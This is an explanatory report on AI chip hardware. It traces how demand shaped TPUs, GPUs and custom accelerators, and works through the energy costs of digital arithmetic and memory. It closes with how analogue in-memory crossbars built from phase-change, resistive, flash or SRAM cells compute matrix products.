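The TPU is the clearest case of demand leading to a new design. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for its data centres since 2006. They decided against it because the few suitable programs could run almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks for speech recognition would require Google to double its data centres. The company started a high-priority project to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and had it working in its data centres 15 months later.

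Google also fitted the chip to its own workload. Most chip designers at the time were working on convolutional networks, common in image recognition, but these made up only 5% of the work on Google's TPUs. The chip was for inference only, and the engineers left out support for skipping zeros to finish sooner. On average it ran Google's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the contemporary CPU or GPU in the company's data centres. Both the TPU and the GPU used 28 nm transistors, while the CPU used newer 22 nm ones, so better manufacturing cannot explain the gain.

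The slowdown in CPU improvement still mattered. If CPU performance per dollar had kept rising by 48% a year, it would have doubled in 21 months, not much longer than the TPU project took, and Google might have found it cheaper to wait. At 8% a year, doubling would have taken nine years.

Software was a smaller obstacle than usual. The six applications that Jouppi and colleagues describe took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code each in TensorFlow, Google's programming framework for neural networks. At $11 per line, rewriting the longest would have cost about $16,500. Google had to write new software to translate these programs for the TPU, but it controlled both the framework and the chip, while most start-ups control neither.

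### Matrix circuits in GPUs

GPUs were designed for graphics, not in response to demand for AI. Researchers found in the 2000s that their parallel hardware also suited neural networks. Hooker gives an example of how much this mattered. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

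The later changes fit the demand explanation better. NVIDIA opened its GPUs to general programming with its CUDA software in 2006, and AlexNet, a neural network trained on its GPUs, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. Thompson and Spanuth report that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue more than quadrupled from 2015 to 2017, and that deep learning accounted for about half of sales. NVIDIA introduced its tensor cores, circuits designed for this market, in 2017, shortly after the market became large. One would expect this order if demand were the cause.

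But NVIDIA put the new circuits inside a GPU that could still run its existing software. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* points out that the same chip could serve both scientific simulations and deep learning. This kept the old customers and spread the design cost over more sales. A company starting without GPUs might have chosen a simpler chip, as Google did.

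Special-purpose chips also spread in areas where AI can explain little of the change. Until 2010, only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used them. Thompson and Spanuth found that the share of newly listed machines using them then rose by about three percentage points a year. Phones need to save battery power, and by 2018 specialised circuits took up more than four-fifths of the area of an iPhone's main chip. This supports the view that slower improvement in general processors, together with limits on power, would have led to more specialisation even without the AI boom. Those pressures alone would probably not have led to chips built almost entirely around matrix multiplication.

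### How strong the hardware lottery is

Hooker's main historical evidence is the slow acceptance of neural networks. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks became widely accepted only around 2012. CPUs were badly suited to them, and the special hardware of the time did not survive. The chips Hooker mentions include an analogue neural network chip from 1991. It and similar projects were promising, but each new version cost too much and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

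Capsule networks, a more recent example, were an attempt to fix weaknesses in how neural networks recognise images. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which gave researchers a practical reason to avoid them regardless of the networks' scientific merit.

Neither example shows how much better the losing idea would have done on suitable hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to test. Neural networks also benefited from much larger datasets by 2012, and capsule networks may have had other problems. The argument is more convincing about costs. Chip makers need a use that will last more than three years, so they optimise for operations they expect to keep, above all matrix multiplication. Each new generation of chips then makes it more expensive to use anything else.

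Analogue in-memory chips multiply matrices, so they can in principle run today's networks, although they need new software and a way to handle noise. Neuromorphic chips that use spiking networks also need a different kind of algorithm, and few AI companies have a reason to develop one for hardware they do not own.

### Custom chips at cloud companies

All the largest cloud companies now have their own AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports a forecast that servers with such chips would make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips would grow 44.6% over the year, compared with 16.1% for the GPUs that NVIDIA and AMD sell. According to Epoch AI, though, Meta and Microsoft make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

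Thompson and Spanuth's model explains this pattern well. Google and Amazon have enough work to spread the design cost over many chips, and they avoid paying NVIDIA's margin by building their own. They can also pay engineers to adapt the software. Their custom chips show that very large buyers are less locked in to NVIDIA's software than everyone else.

The cloud companies' custom chips are weaker evidence that demand produces new kinds of computing. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are digital accelerators built around matrix multiplication, like NVIDIA's GPUs. The five largest cloud companies all rely on the same manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, and two American firms, Broadcom and Marvell, control about 95% of the market for helping design custom AI chips. Designers working with the same algorithms and suppliers tend to arrive at similar solutions.

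Shortages favour companies that can reserve capacity first. By April 2026 NVIDIA had committed $119 billion to manufacturing, supplies and capacity, although it could cancel or change some of those commitments. A small company with a better chip might have to wait for factory space or memory that NVIDIA had already booked.

### NVIDIA's deal with Groq

NVIDIA's Groq 3 chips come from a December 2025 deal to license technology from the American start-up Groq. Groq announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other staff would join NVIDIA, while the start-up would remain independent. Ross had co-written the paper on Google's first TPU. The Energy Mag reports that NVIDIA paid $13 billion at closing and agreed to pay another $4 billion within a year. The total equals about 17 days of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in mid-2026.

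Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM, fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so a rack of 256 Groq chips holds only 128 gigabytes. That is less than a single B200 holds and too little for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits per weight. This design makes sense only if customers will pay extra for quick answers. The growth of AI agents, which produce long chains of text before they finish a task, has created more such customers.

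Supply probably mattered too. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* notes that Samsung makes the Groq chips, so NVIDIA does not have to use its limited capacity at TSMC. The chips also use SRAM, so they do not need high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA has meanwhile stopped promoting Rubin CPX, a GPU with a different type of memory, which it announced for the same family of systems only in September 2025.

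Demand made Groq's design valuable enough for NVIDIA to adopt, but it did not produce the design, which the start-up had already developed. This is encouraging for other unconventional chips, since it suggests that the market leader will pay for a different design once it solves an expensive problem. But Groq's chip is still digital and still multiplies matrices. NVIDIA also plans to fit it more closely into its own systems, adding 4-bit arithmetic in 2027 and its own connections between chips in 2028.

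NVIDIA seems to have wanted more from Groq than its technology. In its accounts, NVIDIA assigned $2.5 billion of the price to technology Groq had already developed and $14.4 billion to goodwill, the part of a price that cannot be assigned to particular assets. Goodwill can include the value of hiring a skilled team and bringing a product to market sooner, so these figures do not show what the design itself was worth.

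### Money for analogue and neuromorphic chips

Investors spend far less on chips that compute differently. In December 2025 Unconventional AI, a start-up that plans to use analogue circuits, raised $475 million in its first funding round, which is unusually large for a young company. The five companies planning $828 billion of capital spending in 2026 will spend $475 million about every five hours.

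The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most capital spending pays for finished products and buildings, while start-up funding pays mainly for research. NVIDIA's research budget is a fairer comparison. In the three months to April 2026, stock-based pay for its research and development staff cost the company about $1.46 billion. That is three times Unconventional AI's funding round, and close to the $1.5 billion that the US defence research agency DARPA committed in 2018 to a programme covering all of microelectronics.

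Hooker predicted this imbalance in 2020. Companies would pay for hardware tailored to neural networks because they could already make money from it, while analogue and neuromorphic chips would struggle to find funding. Hardware made of new materials can take 10 to 20 years to develop, which is longer than most investors will wait.

A lack of funding would explain slow progress, but budgets may be small because investors concluded that the technology was unlikely to beat GPUs. The funding gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Measured results are better evidence, and a shortage of money is a convincing explanation only for designs that have performed well in tests and lack the funds to go further.

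### Whether demand itself makes chips cheaper

Demand could also improve chips in a more direct way, by giving manufacturers practice. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, states that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the usual formula:

*Y* = *aX*ᵇ

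*Y* is the cost per unit, *X* the total number produced so far, *a* the cost of the first unit, and *b* a negative number. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls each time *X* doubles, is 1 − 2ᵇ. If *b* is −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

Many products have followed such a curve, but that does not prove that production caused the savings, since cheaper products also sell more. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes another possibility, that high production is a sign of high potential profits, which lead companies to work harder to improve the technology. Costs might also fall with time, whatever the level of production. If production grows exponentially, so that *X* = *X*₀e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes *Y* = *aX*₀ᵇe^(*bgt*), which is an exponential fall over time, and the two explanations fit the data equally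 well. They are therefore hard to tell apart for AI chips, whose production has grown roughly exponentially.

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses American military production during the Second World War to separate the effect of accumulated experience on costs from that of a trend that would have continued without it. Orders depended much more on the needs of the war than on prices, so production rose for reasons unrelated to cost and its effect was easier to isolate. The paper attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the trend. This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, but wartime factories were learning to assemble ships, aircraft and weapons. Chip factories already run highly automated processes, so their experience may bring different savings.

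Buyers may see little of any saving, as the H100 shows. Epoch AI's figures imply that total sales of the H100 and H200 rose from about 56,000 at the end of March 2023 to 4.3 million at the end of 2025, a little over six doublings. The price fell by only a fifth after inflation, or about 3.5% per doubling. NVIDIA's production costs may have fallen faster, but demand was so high that the company had little reason to pass the savings on.

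Demand can even raise prices for several years. New memory factories take years to build, so if AI companies order more memory than existing factories can make, the extra spending first raises the price of memory. Wright's law may still hold over a decade, but forecasts of AI computing power for the next few years depend on current prices.

### What demand explains

Demand explains the timing of the main design changes better than the other three explanations. Google had considered special chips for seven years before voice search made them necessary, and NVIDIA added matrix circuits once deep learning had become a large business. Demand also explains why companies now build separate hardware for quick answers. The slowdown in CPU progress made these investments worthwhile but did not determine what the chips would do.

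Demand explains much less about why the designs are so similar. The similarity owes more to the early match between GPUs and neural networks, the software that grew up around it, and the small group of suppliers. Chip makers also influence demand. In its last fiscal year, NVIDIA spent more than $70 billion of its cash on corporate deals, including investments in its own customers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Some of the demand that seems to shape its designs therefore depends on its own money.

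The AI market is so large that an analogue or neuromorphic chip with a large advantage on a whole workload would probably find buyers quickly. Whether such an advantage is physically possible depends on where digital chips use energy and how much of it a different design could save, not on demand.

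## Where digital chips spend energy and how much they can still improve

An AI chip's energy use affects its speed as well as the electricity bill. During large matrix multiplications, NVIDIA's GPUs reach their power limit, about 1,000 watts for a B200, and lower their clock frequency to stay within it. The time a calculation takes is then roughly its energy divided by the power limit. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents a matrix program that took 0.6% more clock cycles than NVIDIA's best one but ran 5.2% faster, because it used 5.6% less energy, which let the chip keep a higher clock frequency.

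Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the electricity to run an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's purchase price. A more efficient chip is therefore valuable mainly because it does more work within the same power limit.

### The energy of one operation

Designers still cite a table that the engineer Mark Horowitz presented in 2014, showing how much energy operations use on 45 nm chips. An 8-bit addition took 0.03 picojoules and an 8-bit multiplication took 0.2. According to Patel and Singh, reading 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, the usual type of main memory, took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, or 20 to 41 per bit.

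NVIDIA's matrix circuits reduce the energy overhead of handling instructions and fetching numbers. Google's TPUs do the same with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) estimates that the grid uses each number it fetches more than 100 times and cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold.

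Shrinking transistors from the 45 nm to the 7 nm generation cut energy use per operation by a factor of only 2.6 on average, according to an update of Horowitz's table reported by the chip-design software company Cadence. The energy needed to read on-chip memory fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. DRAM's energy use fell the most, by a factor of 6.3, thanks to better packaging.

Figures for recent chips have to come from several sources. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the energy of different memories, and *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses values based on measurements of the H100. For the B200, dividing its power limit by its peak speed gives the energy per operation for the whole board.

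| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.44–0.52 | B200 peak; Vartziotis and colleagues |
| One 8-bit operation | 0.22 | B200 peak |
| One 4-bit operation | 0.10 | B200 peak |
| Reading one bit from a 40 MB on-chip cache (7 nm) | 0.5 | Lee and colleagues |
| Reading one bit from a 128 MB on-chip cache (3 nm) | 0.9 | Lee and colleagues |
| Moving one bit across a chip | 0.6 | Ho and colleagues |
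| Reading one bit from high-bandwidth memory | 3–12 | Ma and Patterson; Lee and colleagues; Vartziotis and colleagues |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 | Ho and colleagues |

The range for high-bandwidth memory is wide partly because the methods differ. The low end follows from Ma and Patterson's rough figures for the newest generation, HBM4, and the high end is the value for the H100. Fetching a 16-bit weight takes 50 to 190 picojoules, while the multiply-accumulate that uses it takes about one.

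Memory does not always account for most of a chip's energy use. Liu and colleagues measured the energy a B200 used to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 8-bit numbers. All data movement between the processing cores and memory took 17.9% of the energy, and reading DRAM took only 3.8%. The chip used each number it fetched many times, so most of the energy went to the arithmetic, the circuits around it and background power.

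### The energy of one token

For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, the model from the earlier timing example, the energy per token depends heavily on how many tokens share each read of the weights. To produce one token without sharing, the hardware reads 1.12 trillion bits of weights and performs about 140 billion operations. Vartziotis and colleagues put the H100's energy use at 11.68 picojoules per bit read and 0.52 picojoules per operation. At those values, reading the weights takes 13.1 joules and the arithmetic takes 0.07 joules.

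If *B* users share each reading of the weights, the first cost is split among them. The arithmetic is not, and neither is each conversation's key-value cache, which costs 0.12 joules to read at 4,000 tokens. So the energy per token, in joules, is about

13.1/*B* + 0.12 + 0.07.

| Users sharing the weights | Weights (J) | Cache (J) | Arithmetic (J) | Total per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.1 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 13.3 |
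| 8 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

For a single user, almost 99% of the energy goes to reading weights. With 256 users, the weights account for about a fifth, the arithmetic for 30% and the caches for half. Adding more users would save little, and *More than MACs* (2025) also describes a batch size beyond which users wait longer but the energy per token stops falling. Long conversations change the balance again, because reading the cache at 128,000 tokens takes about 4 joules per token, however many users there are.

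The conversations of 256 users would not fit on one chip. The links between chips would add little energy, and the delay they cause matters more than the energy. If four chips shared this model, they would exchange about 1.3 million numbers per token, using roughly a thousandth of a joule.

Many recent models are also harder to batch than this one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. If each token used 8 of 256 experts, an operator would need 32 times as many users to keep the same number of users per expert.

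The calculation leaves out the power a chip draws while it waits. In a simulation from *Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026), memory uses at most a third of the power during decode, because the processor keeps drawing power even when much of it is idle. *FCDC* (2026) reports that an older NVIDIA GPU, the A40, used 20 to 1,800 times as much energy on the attention step of prefill as one would estimate by adding up arithmetic and memory reads. Baseline power caused most of the difference. The highest ratios probably come from tasks too small to keep the chip busy, but the table's totals are clearly too low.

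Faster memory can also save energy, even if each read uses the same amount, because the processor spends less time waiting. *Upright DRAM on Logic* proposes standing memory cubes on the processor. In the simulation, this reduced the memory's energy per token by only 2%, but total energy fell by 13%, mostly because the processor finished sooner.

### How low digital arithmetic could go

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient digital arithmetic could become with CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips. Their model counts the energy of switching transistors and of charging the wires between them:

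energy per operation = *Q* × *N* + *C* × *L* × *N* × *V*²

*Q* is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and *N* is the number of switching events per operation. Each event also charges a wire. *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre, *L* is its average length and *V* is the voltage. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in any one operation, so *N* could be as low as 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000.

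The inputs are uncertain, so Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew them at random from plausible ranges. The central result is 0.2 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per 4-bit operation. If energy grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation would take 3.4 femtojoules, about 200 times less than on an H100. In their published summary, Ho and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

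Much of that improvement depends on changes the chip industry did not expect to make soon. The 2022 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the industry's main technical forecast, projected that chips in 2037 would run at 0.6 volts, with no reduction in wire capacitance and only slightly tighter transistor spacing. With these values and 300 switches per operation, the model gives an improvement of only about 11 times over the H100. A different number of switches could make this figure ten times higher or lower, but the gap between 11 and 200 comes mainly from the wires and the voltage.

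Lowering the voltage is the most attractive change because energy falls with the square of the voltage. Going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy needed to charge a wire by a factor of 12. One study cited by Ho and colleagues found that 0.2 volts used the least energy, while another argued that practical chips need at least 0.5. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so a buyer would need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

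Katti and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that efficiency gains are flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. But Ho and colleagues, whom they cite as a source, give an estimate about 30 times lower, even for 16-bit operations. The B200 already takes about 100 femtojoules per 4-bit operation at its theoretical peak, so 100 femtojoules cannot be a floor for all number formats.

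These figures differ from the thermodynamic limit that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The central estimate for a 4-bit operation is more than 70,000 times higher because reliable switches need more than the minimum energy, each operation uses many switches, and the wires need charging.

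Reversible logic could in principle go below Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information and recovers much of the energy stored in its circuits. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) considers this approach because conventional logic is nearing its practical limits. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible, analogue and in-memory computing.

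Their estimate mainly covers arithmetic and assumes wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, so it barely applies to the 13 joules used to read weights in the single-user example. Future savings on reading weights depend on improvements in memory.

### Which parts of the hardware are still improving

In late 2021 the blog post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* argued that chips had far more room to improve than the industry's pessimists believed. Its author's follow-up, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, reviewed those claims and found that logic transistors were still shrinking, but that the original post had missed how serious the problem with on-chip memory (SRAM) would become.

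An SRAM cell is the same size in an improved version of TSMC's 3 nm process as in its 5 nm process. TSMC and Intel promise just under 20% more SRAM per square millimetre at their next nodes. This slow progress limits chips that keep all their weights in SRAM, such as Groq's. Reading each bit also takes more energy in a larger cache, because signals have to travel further. In the model by Lee and colleagues, reading a bit from one gigabyte of ordinary SRAM at 3 nm takes 2.4 picojoules, more than twice as much as from 128 megabytes.

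Growth in DRAM density has also slowed. The review estimates that density doubles about once a decade. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a single DRAM die will take more than ten years to quadruple, up from three to six years in the past.

In the 2021 post, the author expected new types of memory to help. Several technologies that keep their data without power seemed promising, but little has been heard of most of them since, particularly after 3D XPoint, which had reached the market, was discontinued. The author now thinks the post gave too much weight to the number of candidates and too little to how rarely new nanotechnologies succeed. 3D DRAM, which builds familiar memory cells in layers, is the more likely solution. The same caution applies to analogue chips, many of which depend on new memory devices.

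According to the review, the latest IRDS roadmap moves the projected date for wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm from 2028 to 2033. It attributes part of the delay to other improvements that make smaller wires less urgent, such as advanced packaging and moving the power supply to the back of the chip. The author leaves open whether scaling has reached a plateau or engineers keep finding easier gains.

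Stacking and packaging are still improving chips. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the bandwidth of one stack of high-bandwidth memory rose from 819 gigabytes per second in 2022 to 2,048 in 2026, or about 26% a year. But the stacks are harder to make, and the price per unit of capacity and of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. Ma and Patterson expect that putting processing circuits in the bottom layer of a stack could cut power by a factor of two to three, although stacked chips are harder to cool.

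Another option is to build memory cells directly on top of the processor. Lee and colleagues simulated a processor with four gigabytes of such memory and found that it used up to 24% less energy in prefill than a design resembling the B200. The largest saving was for a single prompt of 32,000 tokens. The saving was smaller with many users, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' measurements, where DRAM used a small share of the energy. Nobody has yet built this type of memory at that size.

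Narrower number formats reduce the energy used for both memory and arithmetic. Storing Llama 3 70B's weights in 4 bits would cut the energy needed to read them for one user from 13.1 joules to 3.3. Memory that uses 3 picojoules per bit, the figure for HBM4, would cut it further to about 0.9 joules. Developers can therefore reduce the largest use of energy in the example by a factor of about 15 without a new kind of chip, provided the model still works well enough with 4-bit weights.

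### What an alternative has to beat

Whole digital chips are also still becoming more efficient, though not steadily. Google Cloud reports that its Ironwood TPU cut carbon emissions per operation, from manufacturing and electricity combined, by a factor of 3.7 compared with the TPU v5p. The v5p improved on its predecessor by a factor of only 1.2.

A forecast in response to the 2021 post gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. In the review, the author used an AI model to estimate that efficiency had so far improved about 2.9-fold for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which would lead to a roughly eightfold gain by 2028. The 2.9-fold estimate is rough, but it is close to the 2.7-fold gain in 8-bit performance per watt that SemiAnalysis found from Hopper to Rubin.

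A research chip with ten times the efficiency of an H100 is already less than four times as efficient as Rubin, and it may need another five or ten years to reach the market. The calculation with the roadmap's values suggests that digital arithmetic could run out of easy gains in that time, but a developer cannot count on it.

The possible energy saving also depends on how many users share the weights. A hypothetical chip might keep the weights in place and multiply by them without using energy, but still read the key-value cache as today's chips do. In the 16-bit example, it would use less than a hundredth as much energy as today's chips for a single user, but half as much for a batch of 256. New chips could therefore save a much larger share of the energy in phones, robots and other devices that serve one user at a time than in the large data centres where AI companies spend most of their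 money.

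## How analogue chips multiply matrices

Analogue in-memory computing comes close to the hypothetical chip that keeps its weights in place and multiplies by them using almost no energy. Most of the difficulty lies in converting the analogue result back into a digital number. The energy this takes rises steeply with the required precision.

### One multiplication in a memory array

The chip's main part is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance *G*, which measures how easily current flows through it. To enter the inputs, the chip applies a voltage *V* to each row wire. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is *G* × *V*, so every cell multiplies one input by one weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a shared column wire add up. The total current on column *j* is therefore

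*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ × *V*ᵢ.

A column performs all its multiply-accumulates in one step. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column then turns the resulting current into a digital number.

A conductance cannot be negative, so chips usually store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells, one on a column wire for positive values and one on a column wire for negative values. For example, a layer might have weights 2 and −1 for its first output and 1 and 3 for its second. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the correct outputs are 2×3 − 1×2 = 4 and 1×3 + 3×2 = 9.

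Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022), in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, give the usual rule for choosing the conductances:

*G* = *W* × *G*max / *W*max

*W*max is the largest weight and *G*max is the highest conductance the cells can reliably hold. If *G*max is 30 microsiemens (µS), each unit of weight becomes 10 µS. If each unit of input is 0.1 volts, a current of 1 microampere (µA) represents a product of 1.

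| Output | Positive wire | Negative wire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 µS × 0.3 V = 6 µA | 10 µS × 0.2 V = 2 µA | 4 µA |
| Second | 10 µS × 0.3 V + 30 µS × 0.2 V = 9 µA | 0 µA | 9 µA |

Real chips are more complicated. IBM's HERMES chip, described by Le Gallo and colleagues, uses four cells per weight, two for positive values and two for negative ones. It represents an input by the length of a voltage pulse instead of its height, so the input side needs only a timer and a few fixed voltages. Its converters turn the current into an oscillation and count the cycles. In its most accurate mode, the chip makes four passes, one for each combination of input sign and weight sign.

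Each of the chip's 64 cores holds 256 × 256 weights and has 256 converters. A core can therefore perform 65,536 multiplications for every 256 outputs it reads. The possible energy savings come mainly from sharing each conversion among 256 multiplications.

Most layers of a language model are too large for one array. *SMART-AIMC* (Chen, Stouraiti and Verma, 2026) simulates LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on arrays with 512 rows. Many of the model's layers take 4,096 inputs, so the chip has to split each of those layers across eight arrays, read eight partial sums and add them digitally. The simulated chip also uses digital circuits for the attention step. Attention multiplies numbers that the model has only just produced, and an analogue chip would first have to write them into its cells.

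### The memory cells

A phase-change cell contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly in a disordered, glassy state. A short, strong pulse of current melts part of the material, which then cools too fast to crystallise. A longer, weaker pulse turns it back into a crystal. By controlling the size of the glassy region, the chip can set intermediate conductances. It cannot do this precisely in one attempt, so it writes a value, reads it back and corrects it until it is close enough. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) reports an experiment in which this worked for 99.1% of the cells that had to hold a nonzero value.

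The glassy material slowly rearranges itself afterwards, and the conductance drifts downwards:

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t*₀) × (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*)

Here *t* is the time since writing, *t*₀ the time of the first measurement and *ν* the drift coefficient. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) placed a thin carbon layer next to the phase-change material, so that much of the current bypasses the glassy region when the chip reads the cell. The median coefficient was 0.006, which means the conductance falls by 5% between 20 seconds and one day after writing, and by 8% in a year. For fully glassy states, they report up to 20 times less drift than in conventional cells. A coefficient of 0.12, 20 times the median, would mean a loss of 63% in the first day.

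If all cells drifted equally, the chip could correct the error by multiplying each layer's outputs by a single factor. The 2019 experiment used a correction of this kind, but cells drift at different rates, so some error remains.

Phase-change cells also have read noise, random fluctuations in conductance from one moment to the next. Measurements in *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) show that cells with a high conductance fluctuate more in absolute terms but less in proportion to their value, so the noise distorts small weights relatively more. Noise and drift together typically limit the precision of such chips to 3 or 4 bits. Syed and colleagues reached more than 5 bits, but in an array of only 10 by 8 cells.

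In a resistive cell, a voltage moves charged defects or metal atoms through an insulator until they form a thin conducting filament. Reversing the voltage breaks the filament. Neuner, Padberg and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* that resistive cells use less energy than phase-change cells but vary more, both between cells and from one write to the next. Most types keep their contents for over ten years, though those with metal filaments often do not.

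A flash cell is a transistor whose conductance depends on how much charge is trapped near its gate. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip by IBM and the memory maker Micron that joins computing circuits to 3D NAND, the many-layered flash memory in solid-state drives. Each cell holds one of 16 conductances, and the results are about as precise as digital arithmetic with 3- to 4-bit weights. The chip selects one layer of cells at a time, so adding layers lets it store more weights but doesn't make it faster.

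Analogue chips can also multiply using SRAM, which stores each bit of a weight digitally, so the weights do not drift. Each cell multiplies its bit by an input bit and puts the result on a small metal capacitor as electric charge. When the chip connects the capacitors of a column, their voltages average out, and the average shows how many products were 1. *IMC-CLINIC* (Chen, Chen and Verma, 2026) explains that manufacturers can make these capacitors almost identical, so noise is low and the converter becomes the main source of error.

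The disadvantage of these designs is that they need a lot of chip area to store weights. Le Gallo and colleagues estimated in 2022 that such a chip could not hold more than about 10 megabytes of weights in a reasonable area. SRAM also loses its contents without power. To run a large model, the chip must keep loading weights from outside, so it saves energy on arithmetic but much less on moving weights.

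The densities in the table come from Narayanan and colleagues and include the circuits around the memory. The chips use process nodes from 14 to 65 nm, so part of the difference in density comes from manufacturing. The numbers of rewrites come from *Nanoscale memristive devices* (2026) for phase-change cells and from *Pr1–x Ca x MnO3‑Based Memristive Heterostructures* for the other cells.

| Cell | Weights per mm² | Noise and drift | Rewrites |
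|---|---|---|---|
| Phase-change | 28,000–66,000 | Read noise and drift | 10⁸–10⁹ |
| Resistive | 3,900 (65 nm) | Large variation between cells and writes | About 10⁶ in commercial products |
| Flash | 410,000 (NOR); 4.8 million (3D NAND) | Results equivalent to 3- to 4-bit weights (3D NAND) | 10⁴–10⁵ |
| SRAM with capacitors | 137,000 for a digital SRAM chip; fewer with capacitors | Low noise, no drift | 10¹⁵ or more |

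A model with 70 billion weights would need about 2.5 square metres of silicon at the density of HERMES, the lower of the phase-change figures, but under 150 square centimetres at the density of the 3D NAND chip.

The phase-change chips hold fewer weights per square millimetre than digital SRAM, even though phase-change cells are small in principle. This is partly because each weight in HERMES takes four cells, and each cell needs a transistor large enough to carry the current that melts the material. Syed and colleagues cut the current at which melting starts from about 500 microamperes to 50, which would allow smaller transistors.

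Published figures for how many times a memory cell can be rewritten vary widely. Some laboratories claim up to 10¹⁵ rewrites for a single resistive cell, a billion times the figure for whole blocks of memory in commercial products. Syed and colleagues tested their phase-change cells for only a million cycles, which was still 100 times the usual figure for the same material.

Any of these cells would suit a chip that keeps the same model for months. Cells that last 10,000 rewrites could take new weights every day for 27 years. But rewriting the same flash cells ten times a second to make room for other layers could wear them out in 17 minutes. Wear also matters for training, which changes the weights constantly.

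### Why precision is expensive

The product of two 8-bit numbers can take up to 16 bits, and adding 256 such products can take another 8 (since 2⁸ = 256). An exact result therefore needs 24 bits, or almost 17 million levels. A practical converter for such an array reads about 8 bits, or 256 levels, so each level covers about 65,000 possible results.

Many of the converter's 256 levels are rarely used. If the products are independent and average to zero, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of rows, while the largest possible sum grows with the number of rows. With 256 rows, the typical sum is on the order of a sixteenth of the full range, so about four of the converter's 8 bits go to values that hardly ever occur.

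*SMART-AIMC* simulates the effect on LLaMA-2-7B and measures it by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. With 8-bit digital arithmetic, the model scores 5.5. On analogue arrays with 9-bit readings for most of the work and 12-bit readings for the rest, it scores 5.7 with 128 rows, 7.0 with 512 and 12.1 with 1,024. Replacing the 9-bit readings with 8-bit ones in the 512-row arrays raises the score to about 310, which makes the model useless.

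Developers can narrow the range by clipping, or cutting off the largest inputs and weights. This introduces errors in the clipped values, so the cut-off has to balance those errors against the benefit of a narrower range. In the simulations in *IMC-CLINIC*, which used 9-bit converters, one method of choosing the cut-offs gave an average accuracy across several tests 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary search did.

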